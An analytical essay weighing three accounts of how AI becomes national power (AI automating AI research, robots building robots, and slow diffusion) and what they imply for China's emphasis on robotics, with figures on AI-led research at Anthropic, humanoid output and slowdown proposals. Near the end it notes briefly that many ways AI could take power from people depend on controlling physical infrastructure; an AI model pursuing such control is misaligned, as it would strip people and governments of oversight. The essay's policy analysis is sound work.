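American investors have favoured software, while Chinese officials have favoured robots. Which country chose better depends on how AI adds to national power, and there are three main accounts of this.

The usual view in American labs is that AI will take over AI research, and that whoever starts that process first will pull away from everyone else. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the institute Forethought, describes a similar loop in which robots build factories that build more robots. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains most by spreading a new technology widely, whoever invented it.

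| Account | How AI becomes power | What it assumes | Effect of China's emphasis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software loop | AI improves AI, and a small lead becomes too large to close | AI can learn research judgement, chips don't run short, rivals can't copy | Loses time, if robots take anything that software needs |
| Factory loop | Robots make robots, and output doubles ever faster | Control software can replace workers, and energy and materials hold out | Gains the decisive asset |
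| Diffusion | Many industries become more productive over decades | Skills and reorganisation matter more than being first | Gains slowly, if ordinary companies adopt AI |

### How fast the software loop is turning

The software account requires each generation of models to speed up work on the next. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the most detailed attempt by a company to track this, estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026.

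The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). "Leads" is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share was under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any part of the work. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, so the result depends on how the company divided and graded the work. The figure does not measure how much faster the work went.

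METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to try to measure how fast the company was improving its models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR concluded the models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

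The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* has the same limitation. It found acceleration on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but none on a fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

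Outsiders also can't check METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The redactions frustrate American critics, but they also keep Anthropic's methods from Chinese competitors.

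If the doubling is real, measuring China's lag in calendar time becomes misleading. Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind an American one, and the American lab then doubles its pace for a year while the Chinese lab keeps to the old pace. The American lab makes 24 months' worth of progress by the old standard and the Chinese lab makes 12, so the difference in capability triples, from 6 months' worth to 18. But because the American lab is now moving twice as fast, it passed the Chinese lab's current level only nine months ago, so the lag in calendar time has grown by only half.

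Some observers expect AI to become fully self-improving soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The newsletter also quotes the researcher Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Those figures cover only a few months, though, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest.

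### What could slow it down

Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If the compute available for research stays fixed, research labour, human or AI, has to grow about 3.5 times to double the speed of progress, and 66 times to make progress ten times faster. Anthropic's staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. With no extra chips, that would make progress 3.9 times faster, well above METR's estimate of 2 times, so the staff probably overestimated their productivity gain.

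Tadepalli's own point is about how much of Anthropic's acceleration to credit to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and counting those chips cuts AI's share from about 80% to under half. This is compatible with METR's confidence that growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, because chips for experiments are a separate input from chips for training the finished model.

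The same equation gives a rough idea of China's position. A lab with equally good researchers and a tenth of the leader's chips would progress at about 35% of the leader's speed. Once AI does the research, the researchers run on chips too, so that lab would have a tenth of both inputs and progress at 10% of the leader's speed. The chip shortage therefore slows China more as research becomes more automated.

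People can also be the bottleneck. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that human code review has already become one, because Claude writes code faster than staff can check it. If a fifth of the work stays at human speed, the work as a whole can't go more than five times faster, however fast the rest becomes.

Anthropic also lists chip production, power grid expansion and the links between chips as possible limits, though it thinks a stall is unlikely. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and was not confident. After that, the loop depends on construction. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a new factory takes one to two years to build, and better software can't shorten that much until it can direct the building work.

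A slower loop would help China by giving its chipmakers more time to catch up and its robots more time to become useful. In a fast loop, China would fall behind for lack of chips, even if it had never backed a robot company. The worst the emphasis on robots could do is probably distract officials. If they expect AGI to come slowly and through embodied AI, they may not hurry to gather the country's scattered chips into a few large clusters.

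### Factories that build factories

In a note they call rough, Davidson and Hadshar expect physical automation to begin after AI has started to automate research, and to grow more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model at once, but making millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let a model follow the job and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate assumes that workers become twice as productive, that companies run three times better, and that office workers who have lost their jobs double the supply of manual labour. In the second stage, robots replace those workers, including the ones who make robots. In the third stage, nanotechnology allows tiny machines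 to do the building.

The second stage matters most for the Chinese strategy, and its speed depends on how long robots take to double their number. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that doubling time in two ways.

1. American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all that output were more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, or in one or less if AI ran the plants better.
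2. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and does each job as well as the best people might be worth six times that, or $240,000. At a cost of $100,000, it earns back its price in five months. The need to build new factories quickly pushes the estimate up to a year or two, and cheap AI labour brings it back down to about one.

The estimate is roughly a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix, whereas the world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Both methods assume that AI can already control a robot as well as a person controls a body. Today's humanoids fall well short of that and take years to earn back their price, even when run for three shifts a day.

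Growth would then speed up, because robots become cheaper as companies make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the stock of robots must double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the stock at first doubles every year, the first three doublings last three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued, the stock would be infinite after six years, so growth must hit some limit before then. Because fruit flies can double their number in days, Davidson and Hadshar put the fastest possible doubling time for machines at days or weeks.

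In this account, a country that leads in both AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. China leads only in robotics, and the value of that lead depends on how quickly the number of robots doubles. In 2025 China installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, a gap of a little over three doublings. If each country's robots doubled every year once it had good enough control software, the United States would have to start more than three years before China to catch up, so an American software lead of seven months would be far too short.

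If the number of robots doubled every two months, the same seven months would be enough. A head start in factories therefore matters most if the factory loop is slow. China also needs to get the software reasonably soon, and the better general language models become, the more they can do for robots. If American companies kept their best models to themselves for years, China's factories would have to rely on Chinese models.

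In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win industrial dominance, and why such states might have a structural advantage. One plausible reason is that a government can build factories faster if it can assign land, electricity and permits by order instead of negotiating. China's electric-car plants show both the speed and the waste that can result.

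### Three million humanoids

The industry ministry expects China to make about 100,000 humanoids in 2026. If output then doubled every year, it would reach 1.6 million in 2030, and China would have built 3.1 million from 2026 through 2030. At half human efficiency, those robots would do the work of about 1.55 million people.

China has roughly 100 million manufacturing workers, though counts vary with what they include. The humanoids would add about 1.6% to that workforce. The table shows results for different doubling times, assuming that no robot wears out.

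| Output doubles every | Built by end of 2030 | Equivalent workers | Share of 100 million | Fleet matches 100 million workers in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 1.1 million | 0.56 million | 0.6% | 2045 |
| 1 year | 3.1 million | 1.55 million | 1.6% | 2036 |
| 9 months | 6.6 million | 3.3 million | 3.3% | 2034 |
| 6 months | 34 million | 17 million | 17% | 2032 |

In every row but the last, humanoids are a minor addition to Chinese industry in 2030. The doubling time matters far more after that. The first and second rows differ by a million workers in 2030, but by nine years in when the fleet matches the human workforce.

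Several of the assumptions are generous. Counterpoint Research expects worldwide shipments of about 50,000 humanoids in 2026, and starting from that figure would halve the 2030 results. If the share of humanoids able to do practical production work stayed below 5%, the 3.1 million robots would include fewer than 155,000 useful ones, equal to about 78,000 workers. But robots can also work at night, and three shifts at half speed would raise the 1.55 million worker equivalents to 4.65 million.

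Even if the price fell to 100,000 yuan, buyers would also have to spend 160 billion yuan to take all 1.6 million robots made in 2030. Today's main buyers, such as laboratories and rental companies, couldn't absorb that many a year. Output can keep doubling only if robots begin to pay for themselves in ordinary factories. Steady doubling also wouldn't be a factory loop in Davidson and Hadshar's sense, because people would still do nearly all the work of making the robots.

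AI that helps existing workers could add more by 2030 than humanoids. If it made 100 million factory workers 1.6% more productive, it would add as much as the 3.1 million humanoids. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold gain from AI-directed labour looks very optimistic, but a gain of a few per cent from better scheduling, inspection and instructions looks more realistic and requires no new robots.

### The slow gains from wide use

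That comparison favours Ding's account. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which can improve over a long period and be used in many industries. The United States overtook Britain economically around the end of the nineteenth century, even though German companies led in chemicals and European scientists made many of the fundamental discoveries. Ding argues that this happened because Americans spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through more of their economy, helped by schools that trained many ordinary engineers. Japan led several electronics industries in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, where companies used computers more widely.

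These gains take decades. American factories began to adopt electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large increase in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and given each machine its own motor. Robots that fit into places designed for people might spread faster, which is one argument for making them humanoid.

Ding's theory supports only part of the Chinese strategy, namely AI Plus, which is a diffusion policy with adoption targets. The plan to build a dominant robot industry and export its products is closer to the theory Ding argues against, in which countries rise by capturing a few fast-growing sectors. China would earn money by selling a million robots abroad, but in Ding's account the buyers could gain more from the robots than China would.

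He has also argued that China is better at producing innovations than at spreading them. For example, Chinese organisations use cloud computing much less than American ones do. The June 2026 campaign addresses this weakness more directly than subsidies for new models do, because it pays attention to setting up robots in particular workplaces. But it concentrates on state companies and selected sites, and diffusion depends on the thousands of ordinary factories outside that group.

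The diffusion account also implies that if AI takes 20 years to change an economy, a six-month lead in software hardly matters, and neither does a three-year lead in humanoids. Supporters of the software account reply that electricity is a poor guide because earlier technologies didn't improve themselves. Whether they are right depends on how much of the delay comes from the technology rather than the people adopting it. Capable agents could redesign a factory much faster than engineers did in the 1920s, but the owner would still have to borrow money, close the line for a few weeks and retrain the staff.

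### Two dates

China's emphasis on robots probably has little effect on when AI can do most of the work people do at a computer, because American labs are closest to that point and the emphasis moves money between Chinese projects. The effect would be larger if general intelligence required a body, since American forecasts would then be too early and Chinese robot data would help set the pace. AI's results in mathematics make such a requirement unlikely.

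China's effort probably does bring forward the other date, when machines can do most physical work, because it makes robot bodies cheaper and gives developers more places to test them. How much depends on what holds robots back. Going from 100,000 humanoids a year to 1.6 million takes four doublings. If a capable control model appeared in 2030 and China had already built those factories, the world could save up to four years of expansion. The real saving would be smaller, since many of the humanoids made before then are small entertainment models, and better software can't make their hands stronger.

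China's emphasis could therefore shorten the gap between AI that can do office work and AI that can do factory work. This matters for safety as well as growth. Davidson and Hadshar note that many of the ways AI could take power from people depend on its control of physical infrastructure, so a shorter gap would leave governments less time to respond.

### Is China racing?

Many American observers used to find the Chinese emphasis reassuring. They read policy documents about factories and adoption and concluded that Beijing saw AI as a means of economic growth. Qian calls this the "thank god" instinct and notes that some people thought the United States had time to extend its lead, while others thought safety research had time to catch up.

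Qian thinks the instinct is out of date. Her evidence includes the Shanghai Innovation Institute's self-evolving system and MiniMax's AI-written code. Neither developer described its work as recursive self-improvement. She doesn't think the labs are hiding anything. Automating coding is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, and Chinese researchers gain nothing by using Silicon Valley's vocabulary.

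Qian's examples are good evidence about the labs but weaker evidence about the government. Nearly every software company now tries to automate coding, so MiniMax's figure reflects ordinary commercial competition as much as a race to AGI. She describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Most plausibly, Chinese developers are racing about as hard as their chips allow, but the Chinese state has not yet organised itself to race.

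Each reading could support more than one American policy. If China isn't racing, American labs can slow down without much risk, but a government that wants dominance could also decide to speed up while it has no rival. If Chinese labs are racing but describing their work in other terms, a slowdown by one side looks dangerous. Washington could respond by speeding up and tightening chip controls, or by seeking an agreement that covers both countries.

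On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Israeli newspaper Globes reports that the plan is meant to slow progress without giving up the American lead. President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

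A slowdown may reduce the American lead less than its critics assume. Suppose again that an American lab has doubled its pace and that a Chinese lab, six months behind, still moves at the old pace. If the American lab returns to the old pace, its lead stops growing but doesn't shrink. If it slows to half the old pace, the Chinese lab would catch up in a year, and if it stops completely, in six months. The Chinese lab might move faster by using AI in its own research. It might also move slower, since Chinese developers train partly on the answers of American models and would have fewer new models to learn from.

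Slowing down also requires something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs adopt common limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. A lab would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but pointed out that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a lab could keep improving its models under a limit on loss alone.

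It would also do nothing about robots. Under the factory account, a pause in American software could leave China free to keep building the machines that later software would control. But an agreement on robots might be easier to verify than one on training runs, because a factory that makes a million robots a year would be hard to hide. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

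### What a late Chinese turn would involve

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was among those relieved that China didn't seem focused on AGI. But he worries that China could suddenly change its mind, because "the later you are to a thing, the higher the cost". He adds that dangerous outcomes would then be very possible.

Greenblatt's equation suggests that the cost is rising partly because a shortage of chips does more damage once AI does most of the research. Money alone couldn't fix the shortage quickly, since new chip factories take years to build.

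Beijing's fastest option would be to pool the country's scattered chips. It could assign most of them to one or two labs, but this would weaken the competition that has kept Chinese models cheap and varied. The 15th Five-Year Plan does not go nearly that far.

Other quick options are more dangerous. China could try to steal the parameters of an American model, which would give it the results of years of work, or cut safety testing to save months. It could also try to slow the United States by restricting rare earth exports. A government would be most tempted to take such steps if it believed that its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage, which is what the software account predicts. American officials who repeat that account in public give Beijing a reason to take these steps.

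Qian, by contrast, thinks that if Beijing decides to race, it would draw on its own scientists' idea of AGI and put more into robots, the data they collect, and models that predict the physical world, rather than rush to build the purely digital system that American labs have in mind. China would start that race less far behind because it could use existing factories and training grounds. But world models need much more compute than today's robot control models, so Beijing would still have to decide who gets the chips. A decision to concentrate them would be an earlier sign of a turn toward racing than any new wording about AGI in a plan.
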